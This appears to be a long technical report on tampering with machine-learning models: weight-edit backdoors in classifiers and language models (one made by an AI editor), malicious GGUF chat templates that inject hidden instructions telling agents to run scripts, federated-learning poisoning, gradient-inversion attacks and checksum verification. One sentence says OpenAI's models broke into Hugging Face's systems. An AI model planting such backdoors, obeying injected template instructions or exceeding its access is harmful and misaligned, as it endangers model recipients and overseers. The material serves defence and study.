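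OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a working backdoor in all three target models. The smallest was a network of about 235,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. Its backdoor was meant to make it answer "0" when a white square of 3 × 3 pixels appeared in the corner of the image. A similar square was meant to make ResNet-18, an image classifier, answer "airplane". A small version of the language model Qwen, trained to sort news articles, was meant to answer "Sports" whenever the text ended with the word "flag".

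| Target | Weights changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trigger success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser | 6 | 94.99% | 94.99% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 83,407 (0.75%) | 91.96% | 90.53% | 100% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 119,300 (0.02%) | 94.79% | 94.50% | 100% |

Before the edits, the triggers produced the attacker's answer in at most 1.3% of cases. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also put a backdoor into the digit recogniser by training it on doctored examples. This changed almost 215,000 weights, and the backdoor worked in 99.82% of cases, slightly less often than the one made by editing.

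So few changes were enough probably because the corners of these digit images are nearly always black. The network multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, and a black pixel has brightness 0. An attacker can raise the weight on a corner pixel from 0.1 to 50 without affecting the result for an ordinary image, because 50 × 0 is still 0. When the white square appears, the same weight contributes 50 and can outweigh everything else in the image.

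Other attempts were less successful. The researchers tested four other language models as editors, and all four succeeded with the digit recogniser, three with ResNet-18 and none with Qwen. One edit of ResNet-18 installed the backdoor but cut ordinary accuracy from 92% to 69%, which any recipient who tested the model would notice. The target models were small by current standards, and the study doesn't measure how often a new request would succeed. But an attacker who has intercepted a file can make many attempts and send on only the best result.

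Larger models are vulnerable too, at least to simple backdoors. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) used an automated search to edit Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it produce a fixed short text. The edit took five and a half minutes and changed about 5,600 parameters, or about 0.0002% of the total. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next word matched the original's at every position tested. However, eight prompts is a small sample, and the same approach noticeably disturbed the much smaller GPT-2.

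Further training may not remove a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers took backdoored language models and trained them further on thousands of clean examples. The models got better at their tasks, but the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time in one test environment and every time in another. These backdoors came from doctored training data, so the result may not carry over to an edit of six weights. Still, a recipient can't assume that adapting a model to their own data will remove a backdoor.

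### Why an ordinary test set can miss the change

People usually check a model by running it on examples with known answers and counting how many it gets right. *HAMLOCK* (2025) writes an input with a trigger as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

where x is the original image, δ is the trigger pattern, and m is 1 for the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere. An ordinary test set contains only images with m = 0 everywhere, and on those the altered model behaves like the original. The digit recogniser in Wang's study got 9,499 of 10,000 test images right both before and after the edit.

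A larger test set helps little. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one of every 100,000 ordinary inputs. A test set of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing it. If it does, the trigger causes one extra error, which lowers the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points and looks like any other mistake.

Even when an edit reduces accuracy, the recipient may not notice. The altered Qwen model lost 0.29 points on 7,600 articles. If a recipient tested it on 7,600 articles of their own, the choice of articles alone would typically move the result by about a quarter of a point, so the loss would be hard to distinguish from chance. ResNet-18's loss of 1.43 points would stand out, but only to someone who knew the original's accuracy on the same kind of images.

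Tools that look for backdoors without access to the original model are not yet reliable enough to show that a file is clean. Tanveer tried one on 22 models, five with backdoors. The tool correctly identified four of the five, but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so no model got a clean result. Someone with a trusted copy of the original doesn't need such a tool, because comparing the two files reveals even a single changed weight.

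### Tokenizer and configuration

The files that accompany the weights are small, and many are easy to read and alter in a text editor. If an attacker swaps the tokenizer's numbers for "increase" and "decrease", a model that summarises medical notes will misread both words in its input and confuse them in its output, even though its weights are unchanged. A classifier's configuration often lists its possible labels in order, and swapping "malicious" and "harmless" in that list reverses every result. A recipient would notice the reversed results in the first test, but could easily overlook a swap of two less common words in the tokenizer.

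A configuration file can also tell the loading software to fetch and run custom code. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws that the security company Zafran found in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million monthly downloads. The library made two separate requests when it downloaded a model. It checked for custom code in the configuration from the first request, but loaded the model with what it received from the second. If someone changed the configuration between the two requests to call for custom code, that code ran without the user's permission.

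The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only the first time a user downloaded the model. The owner of a popular repository could still attack some users by briefly switching to a harmful configuration. An interceptor able to alter the replies could exploit the gap without depending on timing, by answering the first request with the genuine configuration and the second with a harmful one. Hugging Face closed the gap in May 2026 by moving the check to the point where the code is loaded.

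### Chat templates and unused bytes

A chat template is a small program that runs before every reply. Anyone who alters it can add instructions that the model receives but the user never sees.

Attackers have used this method on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the security site Malspark, describes a November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories. The scan found five malicious models, from two sources, with 2,428 downloads between them. The number of people affected may be lower than the title suggests, since one person can download a model several times.

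All five used GGUF, a format that packs a language model's weights, tokenizer and chat template into a single file. People use it mainly to run models on their own computers. In the models from one source, the template checked the user's message for a certain phrase and, if it was there, inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack works only if the model is acting as an agent with permission to run commands.

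The other source, which Düzgün calls Mir2k, combined a template with a hidden program. The header of a GGUF file lists where each tensor begins and ends, and the software that runs the model never reads anything after the last one. Mir2k put a Windows program there that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. A program stored there doesn't run by itself, so Mir2k later changed the template to make the model start every answer with a command for the user to copy. The command extracted the program from the model file and started it.

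Mir2k also took steps to avoid detection. In one model, Mir2k put half a megabyte of filler after the program so that scanners reading only the end of the file would miss it. In the other, compression removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. The templates became harmful only on 26 November, after the models were online. Anyone who inspected a template before then would have found nothing wrong, but would have received a different file if they downloaded the model again after that date.

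The safetensors loader rejects files with extra bytes after the last tensor. This check does not protect against a harmful template, because models in that format keep the template in a separate text file. An attacker can edit that file without changing the weights file, so a recipient has to check the whole folder.

Attackers can also hide data inside the weights. A weight stored in 32 bits is far more precise than the model needs. For a weight between 0.5 and 1, overwriting the last eight bits changes the value by less than 0.00002. Each weight can therefore carry one hidden byte, so a model with 100 million weights can hold 100 MB. Düzgün traces this idea to EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the low bits of a model's weights. As with Mir2k's program, something else has to extract the hidden data and run it.

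Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, looks for harmful templates and unused bytes without running the model, and can rebuild a clean GGUF file with the same weights. The five models are only those that this kind of search could find, and it would not have found a backdoor in the weights.

### Where the real cases happened

Malicious model files are a small but real problem on hubs. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months of monitoring. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites the nullifAI incident, also on Hugging Face, as a real case of model files that used pickle to run code. By April 2025, Protect AI had flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models there. These numbers are much higher than the earlier count of 91 because they include anything that could be dangerous, and such scanners also flag harmless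 models.

PoisonGPT was also on Hugging Face. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", which differs from the real publisher's by one letter, and Hugging Face disabled the repository after they revealed what they had done. An account in the AI Incident Database describes PoisonGPT as a proof of concept and promotional stunt. PoisonGPT shows that such an upload is possible, but it is not evidence that criminals have edited a model's weights to spread false information.

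All of these cases concern files stored on a hub, and none of the reports describes someone altering a model between an honest sender and the recipient. In the two most detailed cases, PoisonGPT and Mir2k, the people who made the harmful file also published it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's own systems in 2026, but through the processing of datasets. Tampering in transit may be missing from the reports partly because it is harder to find. Anyone can scan three million public repositories, but a model altered in one person's mailbox leaves evidence only there, and the recipient has little reason to look for it.

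The number of cases on hubs therefore can't be used to estimate how often attackers tamper with models in transit. The methods would work equally well on models in transit, because a program loads a model file the same way whether it came from a hub, an email or a shared folder.

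## Altering updates and global models in federated learning

Federated learning gives an interceptor new chances to tamper in every round, in both directions, whereas a one-time exchange of a model file usually gives only one. An interceptor who alters an update on its way to the server changes the global model that every participant receives next. Altering the global model on its way to a participant changes what that participant learns, and can also make the participant's next update reveal the data used to compute it.

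### How far one update can move the average

Suppose ten participants each send 0.50 for one weight, and the server takes the plain average. An interceptor flips the sign of one value and multiplies it by five, making it −2.5. The sum falls from 5.0 to 2.0, and the average from 0.50 to 0.20.

The interceptor can also choose the result in advance. If m participants take part and the unaltered values add up to S, the altered value that produces an average of T is

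x = m · T − S

To force the average to 0.80, the altered update must be 10 × 0.80 − 4.5 = 3.5. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) prove the general case in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*. Their proof applies to all the weights at once, so one altered update can replace the entire global model with one the attacker chooses.

The attacker needs to know S. Someone on a router that carries all ten updates unencrypted can read nine of them and alter the last. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out that late in training even a single participant can estimate S, because updates then change little from round to round. They add that the damage from one such attack lasts only a few rounds.

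When federated averaging gives more weight to participants with more data, an interceptor can shift the average without using a large value by also raising the example count sent with an update. Suppose ten participants each send a value of 0.50 and report 100 examples. If the interceptor changes one value to −0.50 and its example count to 900, that update counts as much as the other nine together, and the average falls from 0.50 to 0.

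### Size limits and robust averages

Both −2.5 and 3.5 are far larger in magnitude than the other nine values, so limiting magnitude reduces the damage. If the server clips every value to between −1 and 1, the −2.5 becomes −1 and the average is 0.35 instead of 0.20. The 3.5 becomes 1, and the average is 0.55 instead of 0.80.

Servers usually limit the length of the whole update (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and scale down all its values by the same factor if it exceeds the limit. An attacker can still concentrate the change in a few values. For example, an honest update with a million values of 0.001 has a length of 1, and so does an update with a single value of 1 and zeros everywhere else.

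Robust averaging replaces the mean with a calculation that a few extreme values barely affect. For example, the median of nine values of 0.50 and one of 3.5 is 0.50. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest, also gives 0.50. Krum uses only the one participant's update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.

These methods depend on most updates being genuine. If the interceptor sets two values to 3.5 and the trimmed mean discards only one at each end, the result is 0.875. If the interceptor sets six of the ten to 3.5, the median becomes 3.5. A single dishonest participant can't alter that many updates, but an attacker on a router that carries many participants' traffic might.

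Small changes are harder to catch because honest updates also differ from one another. If honest values normally range from 0.40 to 0.60, an interceptor can change a 0.50 to 0.40 without creating an outlier. This lowers the average by only 0.01, but over 30 rounds it can add up to 0.30, as much as flipping the value did in one round. Altering three updates per round shortens this to ten rounds. Honest participants' training will push the weight back if the drift makes the model worse on their data. The method is therefore better suited to changes that don't affect the model's performance on that data, such as a backdoor.

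*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) reports that dishonest participants limit their updates to avoid notice and poison the global model over repeated rounds. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe "stealthy boosting", in which the attacker trains the harmful update to remain accurate on ordinary data and to be similar in size to other participants' updates. An interceptor who can read the traffic can see genuine updates and imitate them.

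### What interception did in experiments

*SecureDrive-FL* measured the effect of interception on a model of about 2.2 million weights that sorts photos of drivers into ten classes, such as safe driving, texting and drinking. It simulated six participants on one computer, each with photos of three to five drivers, and trained the model for 120 rounds.

Their defence combines two techniques. During training, each participant limits the influence of every photo and adds random noise, a method called differential privacy. The participant then encrypts the largest values in the update with homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add them without decrypting them. The researchers compared this defence with other methods and tested an attack in which two of the six participants were malicious.

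| Method | Accuracy without attack | With interception | With malicious participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Differential privacy only | 80.0% | 10.4% | 74.0% |
| Encryption of large values only | 95.8% | 95.0% | 14.0% |
| Both (SecureDrive-FL) | 82.2% | 78.2% | 73.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.4% | 95.2% | 91.4% |
| Krum | 84.4% | 92.8% | 90.2% |

Interception made plain averaging useless, since guessing among ten classes already gives about 10% accuracy. Differential privacy alone didn't help, probably because participants apply its limits on their own devices, before the attacker intercepts the update.

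The good results for encryption call for more caution because, as with encrypted email, anyone with the public key can encrypt a replacement. The researchers' description of the attacker includes this possibility. Homomorphic encryption also lets an attacker multiply a hidden value by −5 without decrypting it. When malicious participants encrypted harmful updates, accuracy fell to 14.0%, and an interceptor who encrypted similar updates could presumably do the same damage.

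The trimmed mean kept 95.2% accuracy under interception without encryption and took about as long as plain averaging. SecureDrive-FL took about 25 times as long, mostly because of differential privacy. The trimmed mean was therefore the better defence against tampering alone in this test, but it doesn't keep the updates secret.

The paper doesn't report how many updates the interceptor altered per round, which matters a great deal with only six participants. Krum's accuracy was 8.4 points higher with interception than without it. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is larger than the variation of less than 1.5 points it reports between repeated runs. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the collapse of plain averaging is too large to doubt.

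In *Thermo-FL*, Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested interception with physical devices, using two small Nvidia computers as participants and a laptop as the server. They adapted a Qwen language model with half a billion weights to school mathematics problems. Their interceptor added random noise to the updates, about as large as the normal variation among an update's values. After 200 rounds, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with 23.28% without the attack. A server that filtered out updates of unusual size or direction, and limited the rest, kept accuracy at 18.65%.

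This attacker needed no knowledge of the model. However, with two participants, each update makes up half of the average. In a simulation using plain averaging with ten participants per round, about two of them malicious, flipping and tripling the malicious updates only reduced accuracy from 32.90% to 26.69%. Shrestha and colleagues say their filter doesn't replace protecting the connection or authenticating participants.

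### What a check on validation loss misses

*SecureDrive-FL* also includes a check on the combined result. After each round, the server tests the new global model on clean examples that it has set aside and calculates the loss, a measure of error. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation s of this loss, and rejects round n if

|L_n − μ| > 3s

The server then discards the combined update and keeps the previous model. The researchers don't report how often this happened, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed to their results.

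The rule catches sudden damage but can miss gradual damage. Suppose the loss has averaged 0.40 over ten rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the server accepts any value from 0.34 to 0.46. An attacker who raises the loss to 0.45 goes undetected, and the accepted rounds are included in the running mean and standard deviation. After ten rounds at 0.45, the mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation is almost 0.03. The upper limit has risen to about 0.51, so the attacker can do more damage per round than at the start.

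A backdoor can pass without raising the loss, because the server's clean examples don't contain the trigger. The rule can also reject a good round, since it applies to unusually low losses as well as high ones. Early in training, the loss may drop sharply because the model is improving quickly.

An interceptor can even use the rule to keep the model from improving by sending one wildly wrong update in every round, because each rejection also discards the honest updates. Checking updates individually would avoid this, because the server could discard the bad one and average the others.

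### Altering the global model on its way to participants

An altered global model can affect the average too. Suppose a weight in the global model is 0.50, and an interceptor changes it to 3.5 in the copy sent to one of ten participants. If participants return whole models and local training barely moves this weight, nine of them return about 0.50 and one returns about 3.5. The average is again 0.80. If participants return only the change they made, the affected participant doesn't send back the 3.5, but it has still calculated its change from the wrong starting point.

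Altered parameters can also expose training data. In the first layer of many networks, each neuron (a unit with its own weights and bias) outputs its result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule called ReLU. To train the network, the participant calculates a gradient, which shows how much the loss would change if each weight or bias changed slightly. For a single record x that activates the neuron,

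gradient of the weights = c · x

gradient of the bias = c

where c is how strongly the loss depends on that neuron. Dividing the first by the second gives x, the training record itself. If the record is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and c is −0.4, the weight gradients are −0.08, −0.28 and −0.04, and dividing each by −0.4 returns the record exactly. Enthoven and Al-Ars (2021), in *Fidel*, show that the change in the weights after a training step works just as well, because it is proportional to the gradient.

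Participants normally train on many records at once, so the records' gradients add up. Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient then gives a blend of all the records that activated the neuron. An attacker who can alter the model can separate these records. In *No More Guessing*, the attacker gives many neurons the same weights but different biases, so each neuron responds only to records that score above its own threshold.

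Suppose three records score 2, 5 and 9. A neuron with a threshold of 4 responds to the records that scored 5 and 9, and one with a threshold of 7 responds only to the record that scored 9. After adjusting for scale, the attacker subtracts one neuron's gradient from the other's. This leaves only the contribution of the record that scored 5, and the division then reveals that record. If several records fall between two thresholds, the attacker adds more thresholds in the next round. The attacker can use a mathematical test to confirm that a result is a single isolated record.

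*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a way to recover many records from a single round. Once the attacker has one record, they calculate its contribution to the gradient and subtract it. Some neurons that responded to two records are now left with one, which the attacker can recover in the same way. The attack works on an unaltered model, but altering the biases makes it work on larger batches.

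| Work | What the attacker does | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Enthoven and Al-Ars | Reads one update | On average 20 of 30 images |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Reads one gradient | 94–100% of photos in batches of up to 128 |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Alters the model, then reads one gradient | Over 90% of batches of several hundred on many data sets |
| *No More Guessing* | Alters the model and reads the gradient in every round | All 2,048 records from a census data set in 11 rounds |

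### Which of these attacks an outsider could carry out

The server is the attacker in all of these experiments. In the first two rows of the table, it follows the rules but examines what it receives. In the last two, it is malicious and alters the model.

An outside interceptor who can read both the global model and one participant's update could match the first two. Someone who is on an unencrypted connection or controls a company proxy that decrypts traffic can read both. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) also warns that attackers can reconstruct data from intercepted gradients and that interception works best when the traffic is unencrypted.

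To match the last two, the interceptor must also alter the model on its way to the participant. For the attack in *No More Guessing*, they must do so for 11 rounds while the participant trains on the same records. The server might notice the strange updates, so the interceptor would probably have to replace those too. A correctly checked TLS connection would stop an outsider from doing this, but not the server.

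Someone who breaks into the server gains the same powers as its operator. *ARES* (2026) describes an attack that alters a model's weights and biases but not its architecture. It notes that anyone who obtains the server's state, for example through a temporary breach, could carry out the attack. The altered model would then reach participants over valid connections.

The recovery rates were measured under conditions that favour the attacker. The attacks described in *No More Guessing* and by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi need a network whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives every input. In their main tests, participants also return a single gradient, whereas in ordinary federated averaging they take many training steps before replying. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the unaltered model with freshly initialised first-layer weights, so their result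 applies mainly to the start of training.

*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) describes its results as a worst case. A malicious server adds extra parameters to the model before the first round, and the participants do not use secure aggregation, add noise, limit gradients or check the model they receive.

*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) points out that checking the model could expose alterations. Looking for suspicious weights is unreliable, because the attacker in *No More Guessing* can choose weights that look realistic. Comparing the model's hash with one signed by an honest server would reveal an interceptor's change to even a single weight, but this doesn't protect against a malicious server, which would sign the altered model itself.

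### Sending different models to different participants

Secure aggregation should prevent a malicious server from using these methods on one person, because the server learns only the sum of the updates. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that the server can get around this by sending different models to different participants in the same round.

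The server sends the real model to the participant it is targeting. Everyone else gets a version in which one layer's weights are all 0 and its biases are 0 or negative. With ReLU, every neuron in that layer outputs 0 whatever the data, so the gradient is 0. If the target's gradient for one weight is 0.03 and the other nine participants send 0, the sum is 0.03. Secure aggregation has worked correctly, but the sum it gives the server is the target's gradient, from which the server can try to reconstruct the target's data.

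The attack takes one round and works with any number of participants. If they return whole models instead of gradients, the server subtracts the known parameters of the altered copies from the sum.

The participants with the altered model could notice that their gradients are all 0, but the target sees nothing unusual. Pasquini and colleagues therefore suggest that participants who get all-zero gradients refuse to take part in secure aggregation. Too few participants would then remain for the server to remove the masks.

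A second version of the attack avoids that defence by switching off very few parameters, only two in the experiments. The server trains the target's copy so that these two have a non-zero gradient only if a particular image is in the target's data. Everyone else sends 0 for them, so the sum of the updates shows whether the target has the image. Honest updates also contain many zeros, so two more are hard to spot. In tests on three image collections, the attack was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 images, and over 96% of the time in the worst case. All the errors were false alarms caused by similar images.

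An outside interceptor would need to alter the model sent to every participant except the target, and could then work out the sum of the updates by comparing the global model before and after the round. Secure aggregation protocols normally assume authenticated, encrypted connections, which would prevent this tampering, so in practice the attacker would be whoever runs the server or has broken into it.

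### Masks that depend on the received model

Participants can defeat the attack by checking that they all received the same model, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* also recommends. Each could send the model's hash to the others, but the hashes usually pass through the server, which could replace them. Pasquini and colleagues therefore propose that participants sign their hashes. This requires a trusted public key for each participant and sometimes an extra round of communication, which is a burden when phones may go offline at any time.

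They also propose building the check into the masks. Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Flamingo*, a secure aggregation system designed for many rounds of training, describe a simple way to do this. Each pair of participants shares a secret value for the round, and both feed it into a generator that produces their mask. In *Flamingo*, they first append the hash of the model they received:

mask = G(secret value for the round, hash of the received model)

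G is the generator, which always gives the same output for the same input and unrelated outputs for different inputs. If both participants received the same model, they produce the same mask, which cancels out of the sum.

In the earlier example, two participants with updates of 5 and 3 shared a mask of 40, which cancelled out. If the server sent them different models, one might calculate a mask of 40 and the other a mask of 17. The server would then receive 45 and −14, which add up to 31 instead of 8. In the real protocol, the result looks random and reveals nothing useful to the server about either update.

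The participants don't have to exchange extra messages or detect the attack themselves. Ma and colleagues say the method adds no overhead to their system. However, every participant must hash exactly the same bytes. If software rounds or converts the parameters before hashing, honest participants' masks could fail to cancel.

If an outside interceptor alters the model sent to one participant, this also stops that participant's masks from matching the others', and the sum becomes meaningless. The mismatch protects the data but ruins the round for everyone, and the server can't tell from the sum which participant received the altered copy.

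If the server sends the same altered model to everyone, all the hashes match and the masks cancel as usual. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models doesn't prevent this attack. But the server gets only the sum of all the updates, which makes it harder to separate the records or connect them to a person.

Hash-bound masks don't stop an interceptor from altering masked updates on their way to the server. The server can't catch the change with a median or a size limit because it never sees the individual updates. Some systems require participants to prove that their hidden values lie within set limits, but these proofs don't rule out every attack, as Ma and colleagues note in *Flamingo*. Their paper leaves false updates out of scope and describes strong protection against them as an open problem.

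## Checksums and what a matching one proves

The phone call about the emailed classifier and the hash-bound masks in federated learning both rely on matching hashes to show that two copies of a model are identical. This works only if an attacker can't make a different model with the same hash, which depends on how the checksum is calculated.

### CRC32, MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256

CRC32 is an error-detecting code that reduces a file of any size to a 32-bit checksum, or eight hexadecimal digits. It detects accidental corruption, such as damage from a faulty disk or a broken connection. A random change has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of leaving the checksum the same.

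CRC32 offers no protection against deliberate changes, because an attacker can calculate how to compensate for them. A much simpler checksum with the same weakness adds up the numbers in a file and keeps the last two digits. A file containing 12, 40, 31 and 70 adds up to 153, so its checksum is 53. If an attacker changes the 40 to 90 and the 70, which the model doesn't use, to 20, the checksum is still 53. CRC32 uses a more complicated calculation, but after any change an attacker can still work out four bytes that restore the original checksum.

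PyTorch's model files are ZIP archives, which store a CRC32 value for each entry. If an attacker edits the pickle entry, ordinary ZIP software writes a new value for the edited data, so the attacker doesn't have to restore the old one.

MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 are cryptographic hash functions, which mix the data so thoroughly that nobody should be able to alter a file and then calculate a second change that restores its original hash. Researchers have partly broken two of them by producing pairs of different files with the same hash, for MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017.

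| Function | Hexadecimal digits | Making two files that match | Matching someone else's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC32 | 8 | Trivial | Trivial |
| MD5 | 32 | Practical on an ordinary computer | No practical method known |
| SHA-1 | 40 | Practical with a large budget | No practical method known |
| SHA-256 | 64 | No practical method known | No practical method known |

### Collisions and second preimages

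In a collision attack, the attacker creates both files and only needs their hashes to match. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker has to find a different file with the same hash as one that someone else created.

Finding a file with the same hash as a given file is far harder than finding any two files that share a hash. Even if a hash function has no weakness, an attacker can try files at random. With a hash of n bits, matching a given file takes about 2^n attempts, or 2^256 for SHA-256. Finding any two files that match takes only about 2^(n/2) attempts, or 2^128 for SHA-256, because each new file could match any of the earlier ones.

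An interceptor who didn't create the original model needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same checksum as the original. The known practical attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 produce collisions between two files that the attacker creates, so they don't help someone who takes a colleague's classifier from a mailbox and wants to replace it with an altered version.

Collisions matter when the attacker helped create the original file. Suppose a contractor adds calculated filler to a harmless model and a harmful one so that both have the same MD5 hash. The client tests the harmless model and records its hash. The contractor later swaps the files, and the harmful one passes the check. An outsider could do something similar by contributing a small file to a model that an honest team then publishes. Recipients rarely know who contributed to every file, so they should use SHA-256 even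 when their main concern is an interceptor.

### How many digits to compare

People often shorten a SHA-256 hash to make it easier to read or fit into a file name. An attacker needs about 16^k attempts to match the first k hexadecimal digits, so each digit left out makes an attack 16 times easier.

| Digits compared | Attempts needed | At 10 million per second | At a trillion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
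| 8 | 2^32, about 4.3 billion | 7 minutes | Under a hundredth of a second |
| 16 | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 | 58,000 years | 7 months |
| 32 | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^24 years | About 10^19 years |
| 64 | 2^256, about 1.2 × 10^77 | About 4 × 10^62 years | About 4 × 10^57 years |

These speeds are realistic even for a large model if the attacker varies only the end of the file, as in the email example. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes how functions such as SHA-256 process a file block by block, combining each block with the result so far. The attacker can therefore save the result for the unchanged part and reuse it.

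Checking only eight digits is even weaker against someone who prepares both files, because they need only about 2^16, or 65,536, attempts to make two models whose hashes start with the same eight digits.

### Where the reference value comes from

Even if all 64 digits match, that proves only that the file is the one the reference checksum was computed from. As with the emailed classifier, the reference checksum has to come from a source the attacker can't alter.

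Llama Stack, software for running Meta's Llama models, has a command that checks a downloaded model against a list of checksums in the model's own folder. The check finds files that arrived incomplete or damaged, but anyone who can alter the files in that folder can also update the list to match.

| Source of the reference value | Who could still pass off an altered model |
|---|---|
| The same email or folder as the model | Anyone who can edit the email or folder |
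| The hub's record of the file | The hub's operator, or someone with the publisher's token |
| A program the recipient installed earlier | Someone who altered that program |
| The sender, by phone | The sender, or someone who altered the file before the sender hashed it |

Gan and Ghodsi point out that model description pages on Hugging Face may include checksums supplied by the publisher, but that users have no certain way to verify the pages' contents.

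### What PyTorch Hub checks

PyTorch Hub is a system for publishing pre-trained models, mostly through GitHub. By convention, each model file has the start of its SHA-256 hash in its name, as in `resnet18-5c106cde.pth`. According to PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025), documentation last updated in July 2026, the name should contain at least the first eight digits of the hash. The function that downloads and loads weights can check the file against these digits, but this check is off by default, and the official example leaves it off.

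PyTorch's source code shows what happens when a user turns the check on. The program calculates the hash as the data arrives, compares its first digits with those in the name and deletes the file if they differ. The check has several gaps:

- It compares only the digits in the name, so an attacker usually needs to match just eight.
- If the name contains no hash, the program skips the check without a warning. This also happens when the user chooses a new name for the saved file and leaves the hash out.
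- If a file with the right name is already on the computer, the program loads it without checking it.

The same function also turns off PyTorch's weights-only mode by default, although the general loading function now turns it on. An altered file that goes undetected could therefore run code as well as make the model give wrong answers.

One advantage of the convention is that an attacker who tampers with the download often can't change the digits in the link to the weights, because that link is part of a library the user installed earlier.

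A user who has the full hash from a trusted source can get a much stronger check by passing it to PyTorch's separate download function, which accepts an expected hash of any length, including all 64 digits. The machine learning library PaddlePaddle uses the same naming convention as PyTorch Hub and also leaves checking off by default.

### Hugging Face downloads and pinned commits

Hugging Face's main download function has no setting for an expected hash, as the options listed in the company's *Downloading files* show. An error message in *Solving Interrupted Downloads of Large Models on Hugging Face*, a post on the company's forum, shows that the program compares a file's size with the expected size. This check catches an interrupted download but not altered weights, because replacing one number with another leaves the size the same. HfHub, a separate download tool for the programming language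 Elixir, accepts an expected SHA-256 hash.

Hugging Face provides a separate command, `hf cache verify`, that compares the files on a user's computer with the checksums on the hub. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, extra or missing files produce only a warning unless the user asks for an error. An extra file containing Python code, for example, can matter as much as an altered file.

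Comparing a downloaded model's checksum with the one the hub recorded can reveal tampering on the user's disk or during the download. But if an attacker uses a publisher's stolen token to upload an altered model, the hub records the altered file's checksum, and the model passes the check.

Users can protect themselves against later changes on the hub by pinning a commit, which is a saved version of the whole repository. Unless the user names a version, Hugging Face's tools download the latest commit on the main branch, so the same command can fetch different files on different days. Naming a branch or tag doesn't prevent this, because the owner can point it to another commit. A full 40-digit commit hash always refers to the same version.

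Git, the version control system behind these repositories, calculates the commit hash with SHA-1 from data that includes the hash of every file in the repository. For large files such as weights, Git stores a short text containing the file's SHA-256 hash and keeps the file itself elsewhere. Changing one weight or one line of a chat template therefore produces a new commit hash. Someone who had pinned one of Mir2k's models before 26 November would have kept the harmless template, but the file would still have contained the hidden Windows program.

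Pinning only specifies which version the hub should send. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* lists the steps for finding a file that is already on the computer, and none of them recalculates its hash. Each stored file is named after its hash, but the name stays the same if someone alters the contents. A user can run the verification command for the pinned commit, or record the SHA-256 hashes of files they have examined and compare them before each use. The second method also works if someone has taken over the hub.

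Pinning also blocks improvements. If the publisher fixes a flaw, users of the old commit keep the flaw until they choose a new one.

### Why saving a model again can change its hash

A hash depends on every byte of a file, including bytes that have no effect on the model. If two programs save a model's layers in different orders, the files have different hashes even though the weights are the same. Adding one space to the header of a safetensors file also changes its hash.

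A software update can have the same effect. According to PyTorch's source code, version 1.6 made ZIP archives the default format for saved models, and users should save their old files again. Anyone who does so gets the same weights in a file with a different hash.

A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because a colleague may have opened the model and saved it again, or made a smaller, quantized copy. But the recipient can't tell a harmless change from a harmful one by comparing hashes, and should ask for the original file or a new reference value. To avoid mismatches from harmless changes, the sender should hash the exact file they send, and the recipient should check its hash before opening or converting it.

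### Merkle trees

SHA-256 can't start on a block until it has finished the one before, so it can't spread the work on one large file across many processors. A Merkle tree removes this limit by hashing the blocks separately and then combining the results in pairs. For a model with four blocks, the calculation is

h₁ = H(block 1), h₂ = H(block 2), h₃ = H(block 3), h₄ = H(block 4)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

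root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

H is an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256, and the root serves as the hash of the whole model. Four processors can calculate the first line at the same time.

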